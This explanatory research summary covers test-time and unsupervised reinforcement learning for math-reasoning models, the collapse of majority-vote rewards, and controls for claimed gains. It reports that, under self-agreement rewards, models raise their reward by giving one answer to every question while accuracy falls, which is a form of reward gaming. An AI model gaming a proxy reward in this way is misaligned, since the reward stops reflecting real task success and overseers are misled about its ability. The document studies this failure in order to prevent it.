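Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a policy without an answer key. The policy answers each question many times, the majority answer becomes the label, and every rollout that agrees with it earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that training this way on the AIME 2024 test questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on them from 12.9% to 40.2%.

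At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight rollouts answer 15, 15, 3, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 40. The label is 15, which is wrong, but six of the eight rollouts correctly receive no reward. The update reinforces only the two solutions that answered 15, so the high reward accuracy is less reassuring than it looks.

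Each update makes the most common answer more common, so the next vote is more decisive. This helps when the majority answer to a problem is correct, but reinforces the error when it isn't. The updates can raise pass@1 while removing rarer correct solutions that pass@k would count. In one 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

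Longer training makes this worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that all of them reinforced what the model already preferred, and that training on a full-sized set of problems eventually collapsed with every one, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. The reward itself kept rising, which is possible because a model can agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every question.

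Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but often did not improve the others. Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a similar pattern.

A limited amount of outside checking prevents much of the damage. JURY-RL (2026) selects an answer by majority vote across the rollouts and then tries to prove it in Lean, so it needs a proof for only one candidate answer per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that it matched training on correct answers for three models. In one comparison, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. The proof step can accept wrong answers because a program first has to translate the question and answer into Lean. Of the answers that pass, 84.5% are correct.

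The success of other remedies depends on where checking is applied. In one study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. In another, a tool-based verifier improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of what it accepted was correct. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote helped, but using them to exclude solutions did harm. Methods that stabilise training without outside information only delay the collapse, because they cannot detect when a confident majority is wrong.

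### Controls for a claimed gain

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing several model families, adding random and format rewards as baselines, using problems newer than the model, and reporting the evaluation grader and the variation between runs. Their list should also include a comparison at equal compute. Each of these controls can affect what we conclude from a result such as the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 from correct rewards.

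**Random-reward baseline.** Assigning rewards at random raised the score by 21.4 points, which leaves 7.7 points of the gain attributable to correct verdicts. With 500 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 7.7-point difference is probably not due to the choice of test problems.

That standard error leaves out variation between training runs, which was very large under random rewards in the OLMo experiments. If the coin-toss run scored unusually high by chance, correct verdicts contribute more than 7.7 points. Only repeated runs with different seeds under both rewards could show whether this happened.

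OLMo 2 gained significantly only from correct rewards, so nearly all of its improvement requires them. The share of a gain due to the verifier therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

On the newer problems of AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage and meaningless rewards had little effect. This is the best evidence in the paper that Qwen learned something from correct rewards, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

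Rewarding any boxed answer, correct or not, raised the score by 13.8 points, so learning the answer format may account for a large part of the gain. A grader that is independent of the training verifier and accepts other formats would probably raise the score before training more than the score after it.

The irrelevant prompt raised the score by about 19.4 points without any training, so training with correct rewards should be judged on the 9.7 points it gained beyond what the prompt gave. The trained model should also beat the untrained one when the untrained one uses as much compute as the training took to generate extra samples and take a majority vote.
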